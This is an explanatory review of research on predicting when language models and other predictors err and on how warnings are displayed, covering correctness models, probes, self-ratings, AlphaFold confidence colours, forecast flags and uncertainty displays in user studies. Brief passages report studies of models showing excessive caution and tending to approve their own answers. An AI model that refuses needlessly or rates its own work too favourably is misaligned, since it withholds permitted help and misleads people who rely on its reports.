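Language models' answers are harder to score than traffic forecasts. A forecast counts as correct if the traffic jam clears within 15 minutes of the predicted time, but a language model may answer a history question in three paragraphs, which someone has to judge. If the answer is a computer program, researchers can run automatic tests on it. For most other answers, they have another language model grade the answer by comparing it with the correct one.

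Grading errors matter more when wrong answers are rare. Suppose a language model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and the grader mislabels 3% of both the right and the wrong answers. It then marks 27 right answers as wrong and 3 wrong answers as right. Of the 124 answers marked wrong, 27 (22%) are actually right, and the correctness model learns from these false labels too.

Language models also choose their words partly at random, so the same model can get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trains separate models to predict either the share of attempts that succeed or whether the majority answer is right.

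A correctness model can make its prediction before or after the language model answers. Before the answer, it has only the question $q$ and estimates $P(\text{hit}\mid q)$. Afterwards, it also has the answer $a$ and estimates $P(\text{hit}\mid q,a)$, which is usually easier because it can check the answer. Researchers often call a model that predicts before the answer an assessor. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, define an assessor more broadly, as a model that estimates the probability of each possible score from descriptions of the AI system and the task.

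Kadavath and colleagues studied both predictions in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They measured the probability that a language model gave to a finished answer being true, and they trained the model to estimate from the question alone whether it knew the answer. According to *Generalized Correctness Models* (2026), by Xiao, Patil and colleagues, larger models gave reasonably calibrated probabilities when asked directly, but later researchers argued that further training on right-or-wrong labels works better than asking.

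### One correctness model for many language models

Xiao and colleagues tested whether a correctness model benefits from training on the records of several language models. They gave the multiple-choice exam questions in MMLU to eight language models of 3 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts in training). The models answered in free text, averaging 198 tokens, or word pieces. A grader with the correct answers marked each response right or wrong. They used about 10,000 of each language model's marked answers for training and 3,500 for testing. The test questions were the same for all eight, so the correctness model couldn't have learned about a test question from another language model's record.

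The correctness model was itself a language model, Qwen3-8B. Its input contained the question, the name of the model that had answered, and the full answer, followed by a request to reply "yes" if the answer was right and "no" if it was wrong. Training raised the probability of the correct reply, and the probability of "yes" was then the estimated chance that the answer was right. The team trained eight specific correctness models, each on one language model's record, and a general correctness model on all eight records together.

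The table shows how well several methods predicted whether Gemma3-27B, a Google model, had answered correctly. It was right on 78.8% of the questions.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (78.8% chance of a hit every time) | 0.788 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Yes-or-no self-check by Gemma3-27B | 0.789 | 0.197 | 0.707 |
| Percentage stated by Qwen3-32B | 0.807 | 0.166 | 0.725 |
| Same, with five similar past cases in the prompt | 0.833 | 0.119 | 0.796 |
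| Specific correctness model | 0.796 | 0.037 | 0.811 |
| General correctness model | 0.836 | 0.029 | 0.865 |

The self-check was only a tenth of a percentage point more accurate than always predicting a hit. The general correctness model was almost five points more accurate and separated hits from misses much better. Qwen3-32B came close to that accuracy without training when its prompt included similar past answers and their tags. But its percentages were less well calibrated, and it took about 2.6 seconds per answer instead of an eighth of a second.

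The general correctness model had an average AUROC of 0.866 across the eight language models, compared with 0.825 for the specific correctness models. Part of this lead came from longer training, since the general model had eight times as many answers to learn from. When the team trained both kinds until further training stopped helping, the general model's lead on Llama3.1-8B's answers shrank from 0.033 to 0.018.

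The team also tested letting a system withhold doubtful answers. When at most 5% of the answers it gave could be wrong, the general correctness model provided 30.0% more coverage for Llama3-70B than Llama3-70B's own confidence did, and 10.8% more than a specific correctness model did. Llama3-70B's self-check was a weak baseline, with an AUROC of only 0.584.

All the language models in these tests are much weaker than today's best, which would make fewer mistakes on the same questions and so leave a correctness model with fewer errors to learn from.

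### The question, the answer and the phrasing

To find out what the predictions depend on, Xiao and colleagues removed parts of the input. The table gives results for answers by Llama3.1-8B.

| Input | Specific: accuracy | Specific: AUROC | General: accuracy | General: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.704 | 0.735 | 0.720 | 0.781 |
| Question and chosen option | 0.745 | 0.810 | 0.789 | 0.852 |
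| Question and full answer | 0.792 | 0.857 | 0.820 | 0.890 |

Adding the chosen option (A, B, C or D) raised the general model's accuracy by 6.9 points. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the correctness model's knowledge of the subject. In effect, it estimates which option is right and compares that with the one chosen. Adding the answer's full text raised accuracy by another 3.1 points, which they attribute to phrasing. For example, an answer that begins "I believe" may be less reliable than a flat statement. But the full text also contains the reasoning, so some of the gain could come from mistakes that are visible there.

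The team then removed the name of the language model from the prompt and kept the question and chosen option. The general model's accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.763, but its AUROC hardly changed (0.852 to 0.847). It therefore seems to rank answers mostly by how hard the question is and whether the chosen option looks right, and much less by the weaknesses of a particular language model. If a correctness model rates another option as very likely to be right, the system could give that option instead of a warning.

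The general model also predicted the correctness of answers from Phi-3-mini, a language model whose answers it had not been trained on. Its AUROC was 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a specific model trained on Phi-3-mini's answers.

After training on the exam questions, the general model ranked answers to TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, about as well as a specific model trained on TriviaQA (both had an AUROC of about 0.90). But its percentages were misleading, with an ECE of 0.105 compared with 0.023 for the specific model. Recalibrating it with 5% of the TriviaQA answers reduced its ECE to 0.031 and raised its accuracy from 0.828 to 0.844, the same as the specific model's. An engineer who reuses a correctness model on a new kind of question should therefore expect to label several hundred answers as right or wrong first.

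### Rating what a question demands

An assessor has to predict whether a model will get a question wrong without an answer to check, so it needs a good measure of difficulty. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents 18 scales for rating the demands a question makes, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of social science and understanding other people's beliefs. A language model rates each question on every scale from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. For example, a question about where Sally will look for her marble after Anne moves it while Sally is away might rate 4 for understanding beliefs and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A nineteenth rating measures how hard it is to guess the answer, since multiple-choice questions can be answered correctly by luck.

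The team rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, a collection they call ADeLe, and had 15 language models answer them. For each language model, they trained a random forest to predict from a question's 19 ratings whether the model would answer correctly. They compared these forests with two assessors that used the question's text. One was a random forest given the average of numerical codes for the words, and the other was Llama-3.1-8B, a language model they trained further to make the same prediction. The table gives averages over the 15 language models, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

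| Assessor | AUROC, familiar tasks | AUROC, new tasks | ECE, familiar tasks | ECE, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 ratings | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.011 | 0.022 |
| Word codes | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.032 | 0.047 |
| Further-trained language model | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.043 | 0.075 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings did as well as the further-trained language model. Training with them took 4 seconds per language model on an ordinary processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics chip, although a language model first has to rate every question. On new tasks, from benchmarks left out of training entirely, the AUROC for the ratings fell to 0.75, but the other two assessors did much worse. Six of the ratings gave comparable results, which agrees with the evidence from storms that a few well-chosen variables contain most of the information.

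The ratings can also help explain a wrong answer. Zhou and colleagues define a language model's ability on a scale as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. If a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question's demands are 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because the question demands 4 on the second scale, where the model's ability is 2. Tešić and colleagues caution that the weights an ordinary assessor learns don't measure abilities this way, because those weights depend on the mix of tasks used for training.

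Some of the AUROC may come from telling easy benchmarks from hard ones, which wouldn't help someone who asks only one kind of question.

The problem is more obvious in *RPRA*, by Ashley, Le Lan and colleagues (2026). They asked eleven language models to predict, before answering, whether a grader would rate their answer "great", "ok" or "bad". A phone could use such predictions to decide when to send a question to a larger model. The small models typically did no better than random guessing. They improved greatly when the prompt included a "report card" showing their most common grade on each of five sets of questions. But a model that recognizes a medical question and repeats its usual grade for medicine is only making the same prediction for every medical question.

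### Tendencies as well as abilities

A language model can also miss a question that is well within its abilities because of a tendency such as excessive caution. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, call such tendencies propensities and give a formula for their effect. The usual formula for a model with ability $\theta$ and a task of difficulty $b$ is

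$$P(\text{hit})=\sigma\big(a(\theta-b)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where $a$ sets how steeply success rises with ability. Greater ability never reduces the chance of a hit in this formula, but a propensity can be too strong as well as too weak. Suppose a model must choose the best of three offers: 10 dollars for certain, a 50% chance of 30 dollars, or a 1% chance of 500 dollars. The offers are worth 10, 15 and 5 dollars on average. A model that is too cautious takes the certain 10, and a reckless one goes for the 500. The team therefore multiplies a rising curve by a falling one:

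$$P(\text{hit})=A\,\sigma\big(a(\theta-b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u-\theta)\big).$$

Here $\theta$ is the strength of the propensity, $b_l$ and $b_u$ are the limits of the range that suits the task, and $A$ scales the curve so that it peaks at 1. The model succeeds about half the time when $\theta$ is at either limit.

The researchers deliberately shifted models from six families toward one extreme or the other on four propensities: preferring red or blue, avoiding risk, seeking company, and answering questions beyond their knowledge. Combining propensities with capabilities predicted success better than using either alone. However, the researchers estimated the propensities from easy questions, written so that the result would depend on tendencies rather than skill. The gain may be smaller in ordinary use, where models haven't been shifted this way.

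### Asking the model to rate itself

Self-checks usually ask a model about its confidence. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 language models rate their effort, understanding and ability, as well as their confidence, from 1 to 10 after each answer. The models also rated three qualities related to emotion, such as how pleasant the task was. The answers covered 38 tasks, including coding, mathematics, science and translation.

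Confidence was rarely the best predictor of failure. Ratings of effort and ability usually did better, and the emotional ratings were of little use on their own. For each language model, the team compared the AUROC of its best rating with that of confidence. The best rating's AUROC was higher by an average of 0.07 to 0.10, depending on the type of model and the difficulty of the tasks. This difference is partly due to luck, because the best of the seven ratings was chosen after the results were known.

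A fairer use of the ratings is to train a second model on all seven. Boosted decision trees raised AUROC on the hard tasks, compared with confidence alone, by an average of 0.107 for the three commercial language models and 0.169 for the nine open ones. Averaging the ratings did worse than using confidence alone, so the second model has to learn how much weight to give each rating. Effort was the most informative rating on tasks that need reasoning, while ability and confidence were more informative on tasks that need recall.

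The effort rating may work because harder questions take more effort. An outside model could also estimate a question's difficulty, so the result doesn't show that language models have private information about their errors. Bhattacharyya and colleagues leave that question open.

Self-ratings did less well in a study of whole tasks, *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2025). The language models estimated the probability of an outcome, such as a diabetic patient returning to hospital within 30 days, from facts about a person or event. Across 316 tasks from 31 datasets, their AUROC ranged from worse than chance to above 0.9. The researchers wanted to predict which tasks a model would do well on without collecting any outcomes.

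Models' ratings of their own skill at a task were somewhat useful for predicting the performance of GPT-4o, the strongest of the four models, and almost useless for the others. The spread of a model's probabilities was a better predictor. If a model gives nearly every patient a 40% chance of returning, it can't be separating those who will return from those who won't. Across the datasets, the spread accounted for about 60% of the variation in GPT-4o's AUROC and 27% in Llama-3.1-8B's. GPT-4o-mini's AUROC averaged 0.84 on tasks where the standard deviation of its probabilities was at least 0.4, compared with 0.72 overall.

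Good results on one task did not reliably predict good results on other tasks in the same dataset. Only 19% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's AUROC was between datasets, and the rest was between tasks within the same dataset. A company that finds a model good at predicting one fact about its customers should therefore test it again before using it to predict another.

### Do language models have private information about their errors?

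A language model's internal activations also represent the question, so in theory they could reveal errors that an outside model can't predict from the text. A model with such private information should predict its own errors better than an outside model can. To test this, Xiao and colleagues trained two language models of similar size and design, Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, to predict from the question alone whether their own answers and each other's would be correct.

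When predicting whether Llama3-70B's answers were correct, Llama3-70B was right 77.6% of the time and Qwen2.5-72B 78.2%. These figures are weak evidence that correctness can be predicted, because Llama3-70B answered 78.3% of the questions correctly, so always predicting a correct answer would have done as well. AUROC gives a better comparison.

| Predictor | Llama3-70B's answers | Qwen2.5-72B's answers |
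|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 0.747 | 0.732 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.753 | 0.763 |

Qwen2.5-72B was the better predictor in both columns of the table, which suggests that general ability matters more than a model's access to itself. Private information may still have a small effect, because Qwen2.5-72B's lead was 0.031 on its own answers and only 0.006 on Llama3-70B's.

When the two models also received the answers, Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama3-70B's errors better than Llama3-70B did (0.875 against 0.788). Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen2.5-72B's greater knowledge of the right answers. In another test, without training for the task, Qwen3-8B predicted its own correctness with an AUROC of 0.794 and that of four other models with AUROCs of 0.819 to 0.844. A model may tend to approve an answer it has just chosen.

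*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparisons over all questions can hide private information because language models tend to fail on the same questions. In the paper's data, two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions. Perfect predictions of one model's errors would therefore predict the other's with about 80% accuracy, without any access to that other model.

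The team trained probes, simple classifiers that take a network's activations as input, to predict whether a particular language model would answer a question correctly. The activations came from three language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and were taken at the end of the question, before any answer. On the full set of questions, probes that used a model's own activations did not consistently predict its correctness better than probes that used another model's.

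The researchers then kept only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these, probes on the model's own activations had a consistent advantage for factual questions but none for mathematics problems. The advantage was close to zero in the early layers and grew in the later ones, where the researchers think the models retrieve facts from memory. That would explain the difference between subjects, because whether a model remembers a minor composer's birthplace depends on its own training, while the difficulty of a mathematics problem depends mostly on the problem.

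The lead was small. When the team repeated the test with a larger fourth model available for comparison, the lead averaged over layers was between 0.015 and 0.034 for the three original models. For Gemma-2-9B on trivia questions, the reported figures imply a rise in AUROC from about 0.50 to about 0.53, so even the better probe was close to chance. The choice of questions also exaggerates the lead, because anything a probe has learned about the other model's own success is misleading on questions where the two models disagree.

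The results of Ashuach and colleagues are therefore compatible with those of Xiao and colleagues. There is evidence that language models have some private information about whether they will recall a fact, but on ordinary questions this information has added little to what an outside model can predict.

### What a probe learns

A probe that predicts whether a language model will be right may mostly be detecting how hard the question is. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) uses activations from before a language model writes a program to predict whether the program will pass its tests. The probe's AUROC was 0.881, compared with 0.657 for a prediction based only on the length of the request, but length is a crude measure of difficulty. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) uses a baseline that combines the question's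 difficulty, the solution's length and the model's confidence in its words. Activations from early in the reasoning added little to this baseline across different questions. They could still help separate a right answer from a wrong one to the same question, which the question's difficulty can't do.

The text of an answer can also contain most of the evidence about whether it is correct. According to *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), ten simple features of the text of generated answers predict correctness at least as well as probes do. But a probe did add information in one task, where a language model received an ant's moves on a grid and a proposed final position, and had to judge whether the position was right. The study used wrong positions that couldn't be identified without the moves. On short paths, the probe scored 0.70, where 0.5 is chance, and the model's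 own output scored 0.59. The activations therefore contained information that the model's output didn't fully use. On paths too long for the model to follow, the probe scored only 0.58 and the output 0.54.

A probe trained to predict whether a language model's answers are correct may instead learn the model's own judgement of them, because the two usually agree. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) separated them by looking at cases where the model was confident and mistaken about its own answer. Ordinary probes often ranked wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that it rejected. Such a probe would do well on average but fail to flag confident errors, which users most need to be warned about.

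### Newer models and agents

The studies of activations use models that outsiders can download, which are mostly small. Newer models also reason at length before answering, which can make early prediction harder. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, a linear probe on activations from before the answer had an AUROC of only 0.64 for GPT-OSS-20B at its highest reasoning setting. A small neural network raised this to 0.76, so the activations contained some information that the linear probe missed.

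Users of closed commercial models usually have to rely on the text and on self-ratings. Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested models including Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT 5.2 mini and Gemini 3.0 Flash, which are closer to today's models than those in the other studies, but newer models have overtaken them too. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions ADeLe* notes that the first version of ADeLe has no questions rated above level 5, which weakens its estimates for the strongest models, and no tasks for agents (models that carry out longer jobs with tools).

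Predicting an agent's success is a different problem because small risks add up over many steps. If a job has 20 steps, each step succeeds 97% of the time, and the agent can't repair mistakes, the whole job succeeds only 54% of the time. But agents can often notice and repair mistakes, so the risk can fall as well as rise during the job. A correctness model for agents would probably need to update its estimate after each step, and none of these studies tests one that does.

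## How are warnings shown to users, and do they help?

When a correctness model estimates a 30% risk that an answer is wrong, a designer still has to decide what the user sees. That choice affects whether people notice the warning, what they do about it, and how they treat outputs without one.

### Four kinds of display

JamBayes showed drivers a question mark to warn them that a forecast might be wrong. A service could instead show the same reliability estimate as a number, a color or a reason. The table shows each option for the invented traffic service, whose forecasts miss 65% of the time after an accident and 15% of the time on ordinary afternoons.

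| Display | After an accident | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | A question mark | Whether the risk is 51% or 95% |
| Number | "65% risk of error" | Why the risk is high |
| Color band | Orange, for risks of 50% to 75% | Differences within the band |
| Stated reason | "Accident ahead" | How much the accident raises the risk |

A flag is the quickest warning to read, which matters to a driver. But it applies the designer's cut-off to everybody, even though a traveler with a plane to catch has more to lose from a bad forecast than someone going home for dinner. It also hides differences among unflagged forecasts, so with a 50% cut-off, a forecast with a 49% risk of being wrong looks the same as one with a 1% risk.

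A numerical confidence score lets each user choose a cut-off for trusting a prediction, provided the score is calibrated and people can use it. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues showed programmers a single confidence percentage for a block of code. One programmer said that 80% and 90% felt much the same, and participants strongly preferred shading to exact probabilities.

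Color bands are easier to take in than numbers and carry more information than a flag. But the bands exaggerate small differences at the boundaries. If the cutoff is 70, scores of 69 and 71 get different colors. A band's name may also mislead. In the Warn-on-Forecast study, for example, "poor" meant the worst fifth of forecasts, however good those were.

Users can check a warning that gives a reason. If the warning cites an accident, a driver who can see that the accident has already cleared can discount it. However, many reliability models produce only a score, and a program that adds an explanation afterwards can write one that sounds convincing even if it is false.

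Displays also differ in how much of the output each warning covers. A single score for a whole program doesn't help a programmer find the mistake, so some systems give a separate score to each word of an answer or each part of a structure.

### AlphaFold's colors

The coloring of protein structures predicted by AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, may be the most widely seen display of this kind. A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues, that usually folds into a particular shape. AlphaFold predicts the shape from the sequence of residues and gives each residue a confidence score, the pLDDT, from 0 to 100.

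The score estimates how well the prediction would match an experiment. The match is measured on pairs of atoms that lie close together in the experimental structure. It is the share of these pairs whose distances the prediction reproduces to within a set limit, averaged over limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms (Å, ten-billionths of a meter). If the four shares are 60%, 80%, 90% and 98%, the score is 82. *Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions* explains that AlphaFold has a separate output head that learned to predict this score for each residue by comparing predictions with crystal structures. The head's input is 384 numbers that the network has computed for the residue. This is a second head of the kind discussed earlier, but trained on the size of the error instead of on hits and misses.

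Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, tested AlphaFold's confidence scores by laying each prediction over a recent crystal structure and measuring the distance between matching residues. The table lists their results beside the colors and the advice given in *Protocol for deriving distance restraints from AlphaFold*. The backbone is the protein's main chain, and the side chains are the groups of atoms that branch off it.

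| Score | Color | Advice to users | Median error | Off by more than 2 Å |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | Dark blue | Trust backbone and side chains | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | Cyan | Trust backbone more than side chains | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | Cyan | Same | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | Yellow, or orange below 50 | May be wrong, or have no fixed shape | 3.5 Å | 77% |

The colors rank the residues well, with errors in the table rising steadily from dark blue to orange. But the colors don't show differences within a band. Large errors are about 50% more common in the lower part of the cyan band than in the upper part.

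Even two experimental structures of the same protein can differ, because the molecules pack differently in different crystals. In such pairs, the median difference was 0.3 Å, and 5% of residues were more than 2 Å apart. The 10% for dark blue residues, the top band, is about twice that rate.

Part of that disagreement arises because the score and the test measured different things. The pLDDT covers only local accuracy. Suppose AlphaFold predicts both halves of a protein perfectly but joins them at the wrong angle. Dark blue will be the correct color for nearly every residue, even though many will be far from their true positions. AlphaFold estimates this kind of error separately and shows it in a plot of the predicted aligned error, which users have to know to check.

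Low scores are ambiguous too. Some stretches of protein never settle into one shape, and *AlphaFold two years on* (Kovalevskiy, Mateos-Garcia and Tunyasuvunakool, 2024), a review from Google DeepMind, reports that low confidence identifies them about as well as the best specialized methods. An orange region may therefore be one that AlphaFold got wrong or one that has no fixed shape, and the color alone doesn't show which. A biologist would respond differently to each, because an experiment could reveal the structure in the first case but might show nothing definite in the second.

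Other programs also use AlphaFold's confidence scores. To work out a structure from X-ray data, crystallographers often need a starting model that closely resembles it. Kovalevskiy and colleagues describe how the two main software packages for this work, CCP4 and PHENIX, import AlphaFold predictions and automatically remove the low-confidence regions. In one test on 215 structures, predictions trimmed this way worked as starting models for 208, although earlier attempts with this technique had probably failed on most of the 215. The review gives no result for untrimmed predictions, so it's unclear how much the trimming contributed.

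*AlphaFold Protein Structure Database 2025* (Bertoni, Tsenkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a redesigned website that puts the structure in the middle of the page and still colors it by pLDDT. The site has had more than 4.5 million users. Users can switch to other color schemes, such as one that marks the protein's domains (its separately folding units), but doing so takes the warning off the structure.

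*Fold or flop* (Sarti and Cazals, July 2026) describes implausible protein shapes, such as helices 100 to 300 residues long with sharp bends, that often get pLDDT confidence scores above 70. Sarti and Cazals built another scoring program, abstraqt, to catch these shapes. It measures how crowded a residue's surroundings are, finds the 100 most similar cases among 100,000 examples, and reports the share that came from plausible structures. They intend it to supplement pLDDT, so a biologist could soon have two confidence scores to reconcile.

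### Weather forecasts marked unreliable

Energy companies need temperature forecasts for particular places because demand for power depends on heating and cooling. In *Site-specific Deterministic Temperature and Humidity Forecasts with Explainable and Reliable Machine Learning*, Han, Leeuwenburg and Murphy (2024) of Australia's Bureau of Meteorology describe a prototype for 11 sites. It corrects the bureau's forecasts for a grid of points, using boosted decision trees trained on each site's measurements. This reduced the typical temperature error by an average of 11%.

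The prototype also marks individual hourly forecasts as unreliable if any of three checks fails:

- The most important input is outside the range in the training data. This is rare, affecting about 0.5% of forecasts.
- A single decision tree, trained to predict the size of the errors, puts the forecast in a group whose typical error is at least twice the average.
- The corrected forecasts were poor for the three most similar cases in the training data.

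The second check is a small reliability model, but it was trained on the errors the base predictor made on its own training data, which tend to be smaller than its errors on new cases. Together the checks flag 5% to 10% of forecasts. Han and colleagues plan to tell customers when a forecast is flagged and advise them to use other information.

Flagged forecasts had a typical error 1.1 to 1.5 times the site's average. Suppose a site's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 degrees, and an error of more than 2 degrees counts as a miss. Then 18% of all forecasts miss, compared with 23% of flagged forecasts if their errors are 1.1 times as large and 37% if they are 1.5 times as large. Even at 1.5 times, most flagged forecasts are close enough to use, so a customer who checks them afterwards will often find that nothing was wrong.

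Following the advice to look elsewhere can also leave users with a worse forecast. In one example from January 2023, the prototype flagged its forecast of a daily minimum temperature, but that forecast was more accurate than the original grid forecast. In another case, humidity at Archerfield Airport fell suddenly to levels absent from the training period, and both forecasts were badly off. Han and colleagues point out that their flags don't indicate which of the two forecasts is better.

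### Programmers and highlighted code

Vasconcelos and colleagues compared a base predictor's own confidence with a better guide to its errors. They gave 30 programmers at a large technology company three short Python tasks, each with a flawed solution written by OpenAI's Codex, and up to ten minutes to correct each solution. Each programmer did one task with no highlights, one with highlights on code that Codex had given a low probability, and one with highlights from an "edit model" of what programmers tend to change.

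Codex can give correct code a low probability. When it names a new variable, for example, many names would work equally well, so each gets a low probability. In one task, the program had to write a number in base 7, and Codex's solution wrongly added a 0 to every result. The edit model highlighted only that 0, while the highlights based on Codex's probabilities fell on correct words such as "if" and "return".

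| | No highlights | Codex's probabilities | Edit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (minutes) | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Highlighted code left unchanged | – | 73.9% | 35.3% |

With the edit model's highlights, programmers were significantly faster than with highlights based on Codex's probabilities, and they typed significantly less than with no highlights. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance in a group this small. The time limit probably hid some of the benefit, because 70% of programmers reached it in each of the other two conditions, compared with 44% with the edit model.

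To build the edit model, the team gave the same faulty solutions to nine other programmers, six per solution, and highlighted each piece that at least four of the six had edited. The model was not trained to predict edits and could not have handled new code, so the experiment shows what very good highlights can do. A model that had to predict edits to unfamiliar code would make more mistakes and would probably help less.

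### Physicians and translated instructions

A physician who doesn't read Chinese can't judge whether a machine translation is safe to hand to a patient. *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) tested 65 such physicians on 28 sentences from emergency-room discharge instructions, shown with Google Translate's Chinese versions. The physicians decided whether to give each translation to a patient and rated their confidence from 1 to 5, first without help and then with one of two aids.

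Thirty physicians saw a quality label from a separate model that estimates translation quality. The label had three levels: the meaning was consistent with the original, most of the meaning was there, or significant parts were missing. The other 35 saw a backtranslation, which is Google Translate's translation of the Chinese back into English.

The main measure was confidence-weighted accuracy. With $c_s$ for the physician's confidence on sentence $s$, it is

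$$\frac{1}{28}\sum_{s=1}^{28}\pm\frac{c_s}{5},$$

with a plus sign for a correct decision and a minus sign for a wrong one. A physician who was always right and fully confident would score 100%. The quality labels raised the average from 11.2% to 19.6%, while the backtranslations hardly changed it (7.9% to 8.6%). Since both groups had seen the sentences before, practice can't explain the difference.

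But the order was reversed on the dangerous sentences. The table shows the share of physicians who made the right decision about four of them.

| Subject of the sentence | Clinical risk of the translation | Quality label | Backtranslation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause of a fainting spell | Moderate | 23% | 80% |
| Drained knee | High | 37% | 91% |
| Antibiotic doses | High | 53% | 94% |
| Epilepsy drugs | Life-threatening | 80% | 97% |

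The labels caused some of these failures. Bilingual physicians had judged nine of the 28 translations to carry at least a moderate risk of harm. The quality model rated two of the nine "consistent" and another five as keeping most of the meaning. Both high-risk translations were among those five. A translation can keep most of the meaning but get the important word wrong, so a model that learned general translation quality is a poor guide to medical danger.

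Backtranslation can introduce new errors on the way back into English, which make a good translation look bad, and physicians who saw backtranslations did worse on the adequate translations. Confidence-weighted accuracy penalizes withholding a good translation as much as handing over a dangerous one. A hospital that weighted these mistakes by the harm they do might prefer backtranslation, or both aids together.

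### AI answers to medical questions

Experiments from 2026 tested similar displays on answers from language models. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) recruited 192 people who had university degrees and did not work in medicine. Each answered eight hard medical questions with the help of answers that GPT-4o-mini had written in advance, four right and four wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding.

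One group saw only the AI's answers. A second group also saw a bar with one uncertainty score for the whole answer, and a third saw a diagram with a score for each step of the argument. A fourth group saw the answer with its uncertain words shaded red. The table shows how often participants' final answers matched the AI's, and how often they were correct.

| Display | Agreed when AI was right | Agreed when AI was wrong | Correct final answers |
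|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| Score for the whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Score for each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Shaded words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

None of the displays significantly improved accuracy. Shading the uncertain words made people agree with the AI more often, although a warning would be expected to make them agree less. Agreement rose about equally for right and wrong answers.

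Equal increases cancel out only because the researchers used as many wrong answers as right ones. If the AI is right on a share $c$ of questions, and a display changes agreement by $\Delta_{\text{right}}$ on its right answers and $\Delta_{\text{wrong}}$ on its wrong ones, the share of correct decisions on yes-or-no questions changes by

$$c\,\Delta_{\text{right}}-(1-c)\,\Delta_{\text{wrong}}.$$

When the AI is right half the time ($c = 0.5$), the shaded words add about 0.2 percentage points (0.5 × 5.9 − 0.5 × 5.6). With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the same change in behavior would add 4.7 points, but advising people to trust the AI more would have a similar effect. A useful warning lowers agreement with wrong answers more than with right ones, and none of the three displays did that.

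The displays may have given users little useful information. All the scores came from GPT-4o-mini itself, either as its stated uncertainty or as the probabilities of its words, and the researchers note that such scores are often overconfident. They also deliberately kept examples in which the scores were poor. The three displays used different kinds of score, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the shading from the effect of the information behind it. It also didn't test whether the more accurate estimates of a trained correctness model would help people.

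### Verdicts and explanations

A display can also show a conclusion about the answer. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked answers that an AI system had extracted from documents. Some had only the full document, some had a tool that found relevant passages, and some had a language model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer. People with the passages worked faster than those with only the full document and were about as accurate. The explanation also made people faster, but they relied on it too much and were less accurate. Long answers made this worse.

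Passages and backtranslations both give readers evidence to compare with the answer, so a reader can disagree with the answer for a reason. Readers who can't check a verdict or a quality label have to take it on trust. This difference may explain why the physicians did better on dangerous sentences with backtranslation, although no single experiment has compared all four aids.

Explanations of the prediction itself have done no better. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people who saw only an AI's predictions already relied more on the accurate ones than on the inaccurate ones. Adding a language model's explanations made them rely more on both, with at least as large an increase for the inaccurate predictions, and average accuracy didn't improve.

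*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) studied written explanations of weekly forecasts of a household's electricity use. It used two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, in place of human readers. In one task, the models guessed whether a forecast's error was small, medium, large or very large. They were right 41.7% of the time when they had the forecast, its inputs and statistics about the forecaster, and 39.2% when they also had an explanation. But 29 of the 60 forecasts had medium errors, so always answering "medium" would have scored 48%. The models had no skill at this task under any condition, so it is a weak test of whether explanations help.

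Another of their tasks is more relevant to warnings. When the forecaster received abnormal inputs, the language models were worse at recognizing that its forecasts were unreliable if they were also given an explanation of why the forecasts made sense. The fluent explanations apparently made the signs of a bad forecast harder to notice. Nobody has yet shown that human readers of these explanations would react the same way.

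### What a flag has to do

These results suggest that a useful flag must be right often enough that people act on it and rare enough that they notice it, and that people must have a better option than accepting the prediction.

The programmers' behavior illustrates the first condition. Without highlights, they left unchanged 53.5% of the pieces that the edit model would have marked. With highlights, this fell to 35.3%, so programmers acted on them. For pieces marked using Codex's probabilities, the share left unchanged fell only from 76.8% to 73.9%. Programmers seem to have looked at these highlights, found nothing wrong and carried on.

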